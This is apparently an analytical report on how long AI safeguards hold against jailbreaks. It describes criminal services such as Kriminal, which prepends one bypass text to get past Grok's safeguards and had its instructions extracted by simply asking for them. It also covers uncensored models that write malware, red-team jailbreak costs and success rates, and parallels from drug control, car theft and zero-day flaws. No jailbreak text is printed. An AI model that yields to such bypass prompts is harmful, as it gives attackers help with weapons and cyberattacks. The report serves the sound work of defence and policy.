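That research came from ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* explains that the code of Kriminal's website listed its suppliers, although the operators told customers that Kriminal was not a jailbreak of someone else's model. xAI's Grok answered most questions, Claude was available for long documents, and a routing service supplied models from Mistral and Meta. The operators added the same block of text to every request to get past the models'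 safeguards. ThreatDown's researchers obtained the whole block by asking the chatbot for its instructions.

Kriminal's operators hold the jailbreak recipe, so customers need neither the recipe nor any jailbreaking skill. They type their questions as they would into any other chatbot.

The website claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of about eight messages per user. The cheapest paid plan allows about 200 messages a month, so about 92 customers using their full allowance would send that many in one month. The operators may have invented the figures, but if they are accurate, most users had probably tried the free version and left.

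### What one patch does to a seller

Unlike jailbreakers working separately, the customers of a service like Kriminal all depend on one block of text. If xAI blocks that text, they all lose the main model at once. The text should also be easy for xAI to spot, because it is in every request the service sends. An AI developer can also subscribe to such a service and check after each patch whether it still works.

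But access returns just as suddenly for every customer once the operators reword the text, and the customers don't have to do anything. If Kriminal really had 2,300 active users and needed three days to recover, one patch would remove only 6,900 person-days of exposure. Closing the operators' account at xAI would have a similar effect until they opened another.

ThreatDown considers the service resilient for a different reason. Separate companies provide its hosting, payments and models, and each sees only its own part of the operation. The operators could also send more work to the other models they already rent. Still, xAI supplied most of the answers and could have stopped those on its own.

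A patch has no effect on a seller who runs an open-weight model. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Sophos found an advertisement on a hacking forum for Luciferus, a subscription service. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the seller claimed to have built the model and offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Strictly speaking, Luciferus is not a jailbreak, because it has no safeguards left to bypass. Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that the model is a version of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple piece of malware, it supplied the code, which they did not run.

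The last column of the table is an inference from how each product works.

| Product | Price | Main model | Effect of a patch by the model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim's scanner | Free for the first 50 testers | Claude Opus 4.8, with GLM-5 for reports | The Claude part stops for every user until Trim finds a new jailbreak |
| Kriminal | $12.99 to $99 a month | Mostly Grok | Most answers stop for every customer until the operators reword their text or switch models |
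| Free Codex package | Free, with advertising | OpenAI's models | Every copy stops working until its user installs a new version |
| Luciferus | $22 to $75 a month | Probably Qwen | None |

Each user of the free package has a separate copy, and some will never update theirs, so a patch against the jailbreak may deter them permanently. Sellers of hosted services make the update for everyone, which is presumably part of what their customers pay for.

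### Whether buyers get what they pay for

The security company Rapid7 found that many criminal AI services were short-lived, deceptive or public models under a new name. Fraud in this market is so common that many criminals jailbreak mainstream chatbots themselves, according to Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*.

This has been the pattern for years. WormGPT, a criminal chatbot from June 2023, ran on an open model and closed after a journalist identified its creator. Others then borrowed the name, and The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* reports that by 2025 the copies typically cost €60 to €100 a month. Researchers at Cato Networks, where Maor works, found that these too were not purpose-built models. Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University tested a range of early services that wrote malicious code and phishing messages, and *AI's Criminal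 Underground Revealed* describes the results as mostly not very effective.

Advertisements are a poor measure of how many jailbreaks work, because sellers profit from their claims whether or not they are true. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports that a Russian-speaking forum user claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on June 10, 2026, the day after its release. The claim could be true, since 0DIN had eleven working jailbreaks for the same model within days. Unskilled buyers also struggle to tell a scam from a real service that a patch has just broken.

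Security companies have their own bias, because they sell protection against the threats they describe. The evidence from Kriminal's code is much stronger than any statement about how many people use such services or what they achieve with them.

### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

Some jailbreakers withhold a method without planning to sell it. In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator claimed to be withholding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had disputed Pliny's jailbreak of Fable 5 the month before. By early December, it seems that Pliny had not released the universal jailbreak publicly and no developer had confirmed it.

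Anthropic did not restore access to Fable 5 until July 1, and the suspension may help explain jailbreakers' restraint. 0DIN blamed the suspension on a jailbreak that Pliny had published, though the Amazon researchers' findings had prompted it. A jailbreaker who saw this could reasonably fear that publishing another method would get the model suspended for everyone again.

The claim deserves some caution because outsiders can't test a jailbreak they haven't seen, though they could at least examine and debate the June screenshots. Pliny's reputation makes the claim believable, but it also gives Pliny an audience for claims like this.

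If the jailbreak exists, it causes almost no exposure while only one careful person knows it. But the developer can't patch it while it stays secret, so anyone else who finds the flaw could use it too. If the method leaks, it could reach thousands of people before the developer starts work on a fix, whereas a jailbreak that spreads slowly through forums gives the developer some warning.

Telling a developer about a jailbreak does not always get it fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December 5, covers a complaint from a security researcher who in July had described several ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots. The researcher says that one still works and that the company does not answer emails. If this one person's account is accurate, that jailbreak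 has lasted more than four months since the researcher disclosed it.

### Groups and users that leave no trace

All this evidence comes from people who wanted to be found. Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory, so their sample could not include unlisted servers. From the 20 largest servers matching "ChatGPT", they kept the six with channels for collecting prompts. Trim and the sellers of Luciferus had to advertise to strangers because they needed customers. A group that makes jailbreaks for its own members doesn't need to advertise, and none of these methods would have detected the sessions at which ISIS trained Boko Haram commanders.

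Hiring also hides skilled people's work from researchers, who can see the job advertisements but not what happens after someone is hired. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 2026 more criminals have been advertising for specialists who can use AI for them, including prompt engineers.

Studies that miss the private groups probably underestimate how long jailbreaks last. Researchers can date only the jailbreaks that became public, and developers can read the same forums. The 23-day average has the same problem because it omits, for example, a jailbreak that its finders kept private for a year and then abandoned.

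The record also leaves out most of the people who tried and failed, because someone who gives up after a few refusals seldom posts about it. Public posts therefore make jailbreaking look easier than it is for a beginner. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, an older study of criminal forums, found that unskilled users who wanted malware often could not get past the restrictions, or could not understand the errors in the code they received. Much of the discussion under the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected was about whether the prompts worked at all.

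Records of what people actually typed are rarer and more informative. Piet and colleagues took the harmless requests in their data from logged conversations with a publicly available chatbot. When they searched these for anything that drew a harmful answer from a weakly protected model, they found 54 jailbreaks among nearly 20,000 prompts, or about one in 365. The search could not find failed attempts.

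A developer's own logs contain the failed attempts as well, and the private users who never post anywhere, but only for its own models.

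## Red-team tests of how long AI safeguards hold

A red team is a group of testers who try to break a safeguard so that its developer can improve it. Forum users seldom post about their failed attempts, but red-teamers record theirs, so they can report how much work a jailbreak took. They usually measure that work in expert hours, money or number of attempts. These all measure discovery cost, the effort it takes to find the first jailbreak that works.

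Red-team tests measure how long it takes to break a safeguard, which can differ from how long the safeguard protects people after release. A safeguard that a tester breaks in seven hours may protect people for longer than that, because perhaps nobody skilled tries for a month, or the person who succeeds tells no one. In the earlier illustration, an expert found a jailbreak in one day, but it took 91 days to reach half of the would-be misusers. A red team can help estimate the one day, but the 91 days also depend on whom the finder tells and how soon the developer notices.

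### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published the best-known measurements of how long it takes to break AI safeguards. Its experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer forbidden questions about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The institute compared the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in about ten minutes, because a public attack still worked. The second system took over seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and the testers had to develop a new attack.

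The difference was probably even larger for beginners. Anyone who came across the public attack could have used it to break the first model, but there was no known attack to copy for the second.

The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Xander Davies (2025), who describes his team's work there in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls time "a pretty rough metric". One reason for caution is that the testers have more access than ordinary outsiders. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes and its internal policy guidance, let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some protections so they could test the others separately. An outsider sees only refusals, and may lose their account after a few. The institute does not name the two models in its comparison, so it is unclear how much help of this kind the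 testers had during the seven hours.

### Investment and capability

The time it takes to jailbreak a single model also varies with the kind of harm. Davies says his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different providers, some took about thirty minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

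This explains why a company can report strong safeguards on the same day someone posts a screenshot of its model saying something vile. The company may be describing its defences against biological weapons, which may not cover the kind of request in the screenshot.

The thirtyfold difference between the two tests is also good evidence about what makes a safeguard strong. The model was equally capable in both, so capability cannot explain the difference. The institute attributes most such differences to how much effort a company puts into building and testing defences, and to where it deploys them. A monitor that checks only for biological misuse, for example, does not stop other kinds of misuse. Some of the gap may also come from the subject of the requests, because the institute notes that developers can more easily block a category of request that has few innocent uses.

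Results across models support the same conclusion. The institute compared each model's resistance in a public attack competition with its score on a standard test of scientific knowledge. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). More capable models did slightly better, but nothing like forty times better. Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers. A weak correlation with capability does not by itself prove that investment explains the rest, but together with the contrast inside one model it makes a fairly strong case that it does.

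More recent results from OpenAI fit this explanation. In the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training techniques aimed at robustness. It also retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which should stop old ones from working again on a new model. Neither test measures how long a skilled person would need to find a new jailbreak.

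### The institute's tests in 2026

The institute's testers also attacked GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent over 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to the security vendor Penligent, the card also states that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as developing an exploit. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks the testers reported, but the institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

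The "within hours" result is hard to compare with the seven hours of the earlier comparison, because the earlier tests concerned biology, which developers have defended most heavily, and because attackers have since improved. Davies says that his team has responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated methods, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert who can leave a program searching overnight gets much more done per hour of work than one who typed every attempt in 2024, so if a jailbreak still takes the same number of hours, the safeguards have probably improved too.

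### FAR.AI's four models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, designed a test to treat every developer alike. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known techniques, mostly from published research and public forums, into 1,500 jailbreaks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The researchers then tried the jailbreaks on flagship models from four companies.

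The full set had 360 requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To save money, the researchers first ran each jailbreak on a small sample and kept only the promising ones. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the requests in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
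|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The dollar figures estimate what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend before one random combination worked, and are not prices at which jailbreaks are sold. For the two models that withstood every attempt, the figure is a statistical minimum. A thousand failures in a row do not prove that success is impossible, because a method that works three times in a thousand would still fail a thousand times in a row about one time in twenty. A universal jailbreak of this kind might cost far more than $14,000 to find, or might not exist.

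Random search was also much less effective than a skilled attacker. About 6 percent of the random combinations worked on Grok, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. On Gemini, about 2 percent of the random combinations worked, compared with about 46 percent of the expert's. Yet the expert mostly succeeded in the same areas as random search, so experience seems to have made it quicker to exploit weaknesses that a patient beginner with the right software would also have found.

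FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the result of the $58 attack on Grok. It describes the attack as getting harmful information in every area tested, but the technical report required success in only one, and most of the randomly generated jailbreaks worked in few areas. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model did about as badly as the older one or worse. Grok's weakest area was cyber misuse, where the estimated cost was $24.

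The counts of successes are probably a little low. When the researchers checked their automated graders against 600 responses labelled by people, the graders missed about 24 percent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted about 2 percent of the failures as jailbreaks. Both the automated and human labels were based on whether an answer was specific and relevant, so they don't show that anyone could have used it to build a weapon.

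GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's jailbreaks within days of the publication of its system card, although the institute's testers had broken the model in every round before launch. Both results can be right, because OpenAI had by then blocked the jailbreaks it knew about, and FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which do not change in response to what the model does. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because they cost too much at this scale, but acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models. FAR.AI's test is therefore good evidence of protection against people who reuse and recombine known jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence of protection against people with the skill and patience to develop new ones.

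### What Gray Swan's percentages mean

The models in FAR.AI's July comparison already have successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, last updated on December 2, 2026, covers newer models. Gray Swan is an AI security company that runs public jailbreaking contests with cash prizes and uses contestants' attacks to test each new release.

| Model | Date of report | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
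|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17, 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Each percentage is the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguard. It is not the share of attackers who succeed, and a low figure can be less reassuring than it looks because people try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

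1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker would have an even chance of success after 50 attempts if each had a 1.4 percent chance of working, or after 12 attempts at 5.7 percent. One person could make either number of attempts in an afternoon.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Someone who misunderstands why a method fails may repeat the mistake a hundred times, and someone who has found a weakness can reuse it. In Gray Swan's contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, break rates ranged from 0.3 percent for the hardest model to 11.4 percent for the easiest. The listed totals are 4,508 participants, 5.7 million messages and 157,308 breaks, or 2.8 percent of attempts. Only 1,179 participants, about one in four, achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 each.

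The participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If success depended only on luck, anyone who sent that many would almost certainly have broken the safeguards at least once. Some of the unsuccessful participants probably gave up after a few tries, so persistence may explain as much of the difference between participants as skill does. Whichever matters more, an average success rate per attempt overstates how often a casual beginner will succeed and understates how often a practised jailbreaker will.

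Breaking a model in one attempt is also a smaller achievement than finding a universal jailbreak, so Gray Swan's percentages do not convert into the institute's hours or FAR.AI's dollars. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces another measure, an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests, including under common attacks, with how often it answers harmless ones. The index is useful for choosing a product, but it does not measure how long a determined person would take to break one. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

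### From expert hours to calendar time

Expert hours become days or weeks only after someone decides how many experts are working. Suppose that an outsider needs ten times as long as the institute's testers did for the harder model, or 70 hours on average, and can spare five hours a week. If every hour of work has the same chance of success, the average wait in weeks for the first jailbreak is

*T* = *H* / (*n* × *w*)

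where *H* is the average number of hours one person needs, *n* is the number of people working separately, and *w* is the hours each of them works in a week.

One assumption about *n* is that only two skilled people are trying, as might be true of a small militant group. The other is that 1,000 are trying, a little under the number who broke a model in Gray Swan's contest.

| | Two people | 1,000 people |
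|---|---|---|
| Combined effort per week | 10 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Average wait for the first jailbreak | 7 weeks | About 2 hours |
| Average wait if each person first needs 10 of the 70 hours to prepare | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |

Finding a jailbreak can therefore take nearly two months or part of an afternoon, even when the total effort required is the same. The last row accounts for work that people cannot divide up. If everyone has to spend ten hours learning how the model responds before they can succeed, even a huge crowd has to wait two weeks.

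The number of people also determines how much delay a stronger safeguard adds. Under the same assumption, an outsider would need 100 minutes of work to break the institute's ten-minute model. Two people would break it in a little over a day, so the stronger safeguard adds nearly seven weeks. With 1,000 people and no preparation, it adds about two hours, which is too short to be of practical use.

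It is hard to say which assumption is more accurate. Popular models attract thousands of curious people, but most of them have no interest in building a weapon, and contest participants hand their discoveries to people who want to fix them. The estimate should count only skilled people who would exploit a jailbreak themselves or pass it to someone who would. Nobody knows how many there are, and the number could easily change after a group like ISIS trains another class.

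Red-team tests estimate only how long a jailbreak takes to discover. The finder pays the discovery cost once, and everyone who receives the recipe afterwards avoids it. The chatbot service Kriminal's cheapest plan is $12.99 a month, and at that price a seller would recover a $14,000 discovery cost from about 1,080 monthly payments. A cost that would stop a lone beginner could be an ordinary business expense for someone with customers. Estimating risk from testers' effort therefore requires a model of how the recipe spreads and how quickly the developer repairs the flaw.

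### Whether attackers just use the weakest model

A strong safeguard may also achieve little if attackers can switch to another model, a problem called displacement. Displacement is FAR.AI's main reason for comparing companies. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could "shop around" for another model if one refuses. Former Boko Haram members described doing this. On this view, it doesn't matter that breaking Claude or GPT might cost $14,000 if an attacker can break Grok for $58.

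The usual reply is that models differ in uplift, or how much they help an attacker. Suppose someone has a 5 percent chance of completing a harmful project without AI, 15 percent with a poorly protected model and 25 percent with a better, well-protected one. If the better model's safeguard holds, the attacker switches to the poorly protected model and has a 15 percent chance instead of 25, so the safeguard has removed half of the danger that AI would have added. But if the poorly protected model could have raised the chance to 24 percent, the safeguard would remove almost none of that danger.

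The strength of the reply therefore depends on the task. The Boko Haram units got help with conventional weapons and tactics from models released in 2024 or earlier, and any leading model today could presumably provide the same help. For a group with such modest needs, one company's strong safeguard is mostly an inconvenience. The reply is much stronger for tasks that only the newest models can do, such as finding serious flaws in well-defended software.

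Safeguards on closed models give only temporary protection, because open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, later reach similar abilities. UK AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A safeguard on a leading model can keep a new cyber ability from most attackers for about as long as this gap lasts, provided that the developer keeps finding and blocking jailbreaks. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can use the time to prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software before attackers find the flaws.

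The weakest safeguards can be on highly capable models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their companies' flagships when FAR.AI tested them, and FAR.AI found hardly any connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. An attacker who switches to a model that is easier to jailbreak may therefore lose very little capability.

FAR.AI says an attacker who switches between models might give up, settle for something less harmful, or attract the attention of security staff before finding one that complies. A lone beginner who knows only one chatbot may not find one in time, but a trained unit with accounts at several companies probably will.

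Against that kind of attacker, the protection one company's safeguards provide depends on the other companies' safeguards. If the four models in the July test were equally useful for some project, the cheapest one to break would have cost $58. If only Grok's developer had matched the two strongest models' safeguards, the cost would have risen to just $278, because Gemini would still have been available. It would have passed $14,000 only if Google had matched them too. FAR.AI argues that both companies could do this without new research, because other developers already use defences against every class of attack that succeeded.

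## How long crime controls and software flaws have lasted

A red-team test ends once someone breaks the safeguard, so it can't show how protection declines afterwards. Drug enforcement, car insurance and computer security have records covering years before and after a protection failed. In some cases, harm returned because new people learned a method. In others, criminals found a new supply of something the authorities had cut off, or too few people had installed an available repair. The reason harm returned matters as much as how fast it returned, because slow installation is hardly a problem for a hosted AI model.

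### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Methamphetamine makers depend on ingredients that only large industrial plants can produce, so governments have few suppliers to watch. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted that supply. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured what happened to the market and to the drug's users.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
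| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 percent | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50 percent | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35 percent | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50 percent | Close to their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

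The price returned to normal within four months, but the other measures took much longer to recover. A gram at 20 percent purity contains less than a quarter as much of the drug as a gram at 90 percent, so the price per gram can be normal during a shortage. Measuring the effect of a jailbreak patch poses a similar problem, because a replacement may appear on a forum within days, while most people who used the old jailbreak go without one for much longer.

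The government's action cut off producers' ingredients, but they still knew how to make the drug, and the harm returned when they found a new supply. Account bans have the same limitation, because a banned user who is good at jailbreaking needs only another account.

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, describe how drug producers responded to each new law by switching to sources of ingredients it did not cover. A 1988 federal law controlled the ingredients as bulk powder but not in processed forms. Three more laws by 2000 covered further products and smaller quantities, but the last two still exempted medicines in one common kind of packaging.

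Dobkin and Nicosia credit the success of the 1995 crackdown on methamphetamine ingredients to a highly concentrated market. In a passage that Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, they warn that governments may find it difficult to repeat that success with cocaine or heroin, whose supply is less centralised. The most capable AI models also come from only a few companies, so cutting off access to them could work for a while, at least for tasks that no open-weight model can do yet.

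### When one state tightened its rules

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted sales of cold medicines that contained ingredients for methamphetamine. Because the laws took effect on different dates, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare states with a law to states that did not have one yet. They estimate that the laws cut the number of laboratories by 36 percent. Most of the laboratories that disappeared were small, so domestic production fell by only about 25 percent.

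Consumption did not measurably change. Dobkin and colleagues found no effect on drug arrests or on drug tests of employees and hospital patients, and no rise in the quality-adjusted price. People could apparently get methamphetamine from outside their state, and imports from Mexico were growing at about the same time.

A state that judges its success by the number of drug laboratories could meet its goal while its residents use as much of the drug as before. Similarly, an AI company that counts only the misuse it blocks could overlook attackers who move to another company's chatbot.

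The state laws are better evidence than the 1995 shortage of what an ordinary control achieves. The earlier study relies mainly on one national event, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the recovery. Most controls should also have a smaller effect than that event did. Dobkin and colleagues think that it and a heroin shortage in Australia were probably the largest and most abrupt drops in drug supply in any developed country in 40 years.

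Another methamphetamine shortage followed in 2007, as Mexico moved to ban the drug's ingredients. The price of a pure gram rose 90 percent that year, from $149.78 to $284.12, according to the US Department of Justice. U.S. Pharmacist reports that it had fallen to $238 by the second quarter of 2008, which reversed about a third of the rise in roughly half a year. The Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States* describes further falls through 2009. The price fell back more slowly than in 1995, perhaps because a national ban is harder to get around than action against particular suppliers.

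Researchers don't always agree on why a shortage happened. Dobkin and colleagues trace the Australian shortage to the Taliban's suppression of poppy growing. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* lists the shortage among several isolated, temporary reductions, and says it is unclear why they happened when similar efforts elsewhere had no such effect.

### How a car theft method spread

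The thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars in the United States are a closer match for a jailbreak recipe. Many of these cars lacked an immobiliser, an electronic device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research group that US car insurers support, reports in *Hyundai and Kia theft losses* (2021) that immobilisers were standard on 26 percent of the two makers' 2015 model lines, compared with 96 percent for other makers.

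The weakness did little harm for years. Some of the vulnerable cars dated from 2011, but in 2019 thieves targeted Hyundais and Kias about as often as other makes. HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) covers what happened after that.

| Date | Event | Time since the rise began |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | Theft claims for Hyundais and Kias start to climb above the average | 0 |
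| First half of 2021 | Claims reach 33 times their 2019 rate in Wisconsin and 16 times in Colorado, but only 1.35 times elsewhere | Up to 12 months |
| February 2023 | The makers begin a free-standing software upgrade programme | About 2½ years |
| July 2023 | Claims begin to fall | About 3 years |
| December 2024 | Claims for the cars eligible for the upgrade are about 70 percent below their peak | About 4½ years |

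The method therefore took two to two and a half years to go from a mostly local practice to its national peak. In some months at that peak, the eligible cars had more than 37 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for one year). The average for all makes stayed below three.

HLDI attributes the rise partly to instructional videos on social media. KTVZ's *After a rash of stolen cars, Hyundai and Kia’s new anti-theft software* says outright that social media posts sparked a tenfold increase in thefts. Insurance claims can't show how a particular thief learned the method. Some thieves probably watched a video, and others probably learned from friends, as young offenders in custody seem to.

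HLDI compared Hyundais and Kias from model years 2015 to 2019 with other makes from the same years. Their claim rates were nearly identical in 2019, but by the first half of 2021 the rate for Hyundais and Kias was almost 80 percent higher. Knowledge of the weakness is the most likely reason, since the cars themselves had not changed. The pandemic and a rise in catalytic converter thefts were other possible causes, but they would have affected other makes too.

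A video can spread across the country in a day, so the two years were probably how long it took for enough people to become interested. A thief also has to find a suitable car and risk arrest. Someone with a jailbreak recipe needs only an account, so use of a public recipe should peak much sooner.

### What the software upgrade achieved

By December 2024, 23 months after the anti-theft software upgrade for Hyundais and Kias began, about 2.6 million of the 6.5 million eligible cars (40 percent) had it. According to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, 30 percent of the Hyundais and 28 percent of the Kias already had it by December 2023, so uptake had slowed. The totals may include some scrapped cars, so the share among cars still on the road is probably higher. Among insured Hyundais, the share with the upgrade ranged from 42 to 73 percent,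 depending on the state.

The upgrade takes effect only when the driver locks the doors with the key fob, so even an upgraded car is sometimes unprotected.

HLDI compared upgraded cars with eligible cars without the upgrade, adjusting for the model, the state, how built-up the area was and the driver's age, among other things. Upgraded cars had 46 percent fewer theft claims and 52 percent fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. They also had 50 percent more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves damaged cars they then failed to steal.

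The upgrade's effect looks smaller than in earlier reports, in which IIHS gave a 53 percent reduction in theft claims and KTVZ a 64 percent reduction in thefts of whole vehicles. Claims for upgraded cars fell during 2024, but the gap between upgraded and unprotected cars narrowed because thieves were also stealing fewer of the unprotected ones. The ratio between the two groups is therefore a poor measure of whether thieves were learning to beat the new software.

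The upgrade itself can explain only a small part of the overall decline. If 40 percent of cars have 46 percent fewer claims, the total falls by about 18 percent:

0.40 × 0.46 = 0.18

Even if every state had matched the highest Hyundai share, 73 percent, the total would have fallen by only about 34 percent. It actually fell by about 70 percent. HLDI suggests that the upgrade and greater public awareness also deterred thieves from trying unprotected cars. A thief cannot easily tell from a distance which cars have the upgrade, and upgraded cars carry a warning sticker. The trend may also have gone out of fashion, or police may have arrested some of the most active thieves.

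Hyundais and Kias made up 21 percent of US vehicle thefts in 2023, 16 percent in 2024 and 14 percent in 2025, according to The Truth About Cars' *Car Thefts Dropped 23 Percent with Hyundai Elantra Most Stolen*. The Elantra was still the country's most stolen car. New knowledge started this wave of thefts, and slow repairs prolonged it. The makers took about two and a half years to begin offering the upgrade, and most eligible cars still lacked it almost two years later.

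### How long secret software flaws survive

Software makers have more experience repairing products that other people own. A zero-day is a software flaw for which the maker has not released a fix. The name refers to how many days the maker has known about the flaw. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Someone who finds a zero-day can keep it secret, sell it or report it, much as a jailbreaker can with a jailbreak.

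*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined one private group's collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. It estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after someone discovers the flaw, though the average could plausibly be anywhere from 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5.

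If a flaw had the same chance of becoming public in every year, the share still secret after *t* years would be:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/6.9)

This formula gives 25 percent after 9.5 years, which matches the data. It gives 80 percent after 1.5 years, but the actual share was about 75 percent, so flaws become public slightly faster at first than a constant risk would imply. Ablon and Bogart tested whether characteristics such as the type of flaw or the platform distinguished the short-lived flaws, but found no statistically significant association. Their sample may have been too small to detect one.

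They also estimated how often outsiders find and disclose a flaw that the group already holds. The typical figure was 0.9 percent over 90 days and 5.7 percent over a year. Over the full 14 years it was 40 percent.

Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for such low rates. Flaws may be very hard to find, or software may contain so many that two people searching the same program usually find different ones. Both explanations could be true of the same program. Patching a flaw makes software noticeably safer if flaws are rare, but if they are plentiful, an attacker can probably find another.

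Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study's collection is small and perhaps unusual. It also notes that RAND measured how often flaws became public, although the greater worry is that a hostile government might find the same flaw and keep it secret. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that an average life of about one year was closer to Brown's experience, with a maximum of three years.

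Flaws probably survive for less time now. The collection ends in March 2016, long before AI models could search programs for weaknesses. In Ablon and Bogart's data, exploits that the group had bought from others also had a shorter life, 1.4 years on average. A seller may have had several customers, and each additional holder makes a leak more likely.

### Secret attacks before disclosure

Using a flaw may also shorten its life. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes their 2012 study of how long attackers used flaws before anyone disclosed them. They had records of programs downloaded onto 11 million real computers running products from the security company Symantec.

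They started with flaws that were already public and identified malicious files known to exploit them. They then searched the download records for each file's first appearance. They counted a zero-day attack if someone had downloaded the file before the flaw became public.

The search found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. These are minimum figures, because the records began in February 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier.

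The 312 days are far shorter than RAND's 6.9 years, but the two studies measure from different starting points. Ablon and Bogart count from the day someone found a flaw, including flaws that may never have been used, while Bilge and Dumitras count from the first attack they could detect. Each attack also gives defenders a chance to notice something wrong, so a flaw in active use should become public sooner than an unused one. Brown's estimate of one year fits that explanation, since Brown's customers presumably use what they buy.

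Most secret attacks were small, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The exceptions were much larger. A worm called Conficker infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

The method could find only flaws that eventually became public, so it missed any that attackers still keep secret. It also missed about eight known zero-days a year, including some that attackers exploited through websites or in narrowly targeted attacks. Studies of public jailbreaks likewise miss groups that never post anything.

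### What happens after a flaw becomes public

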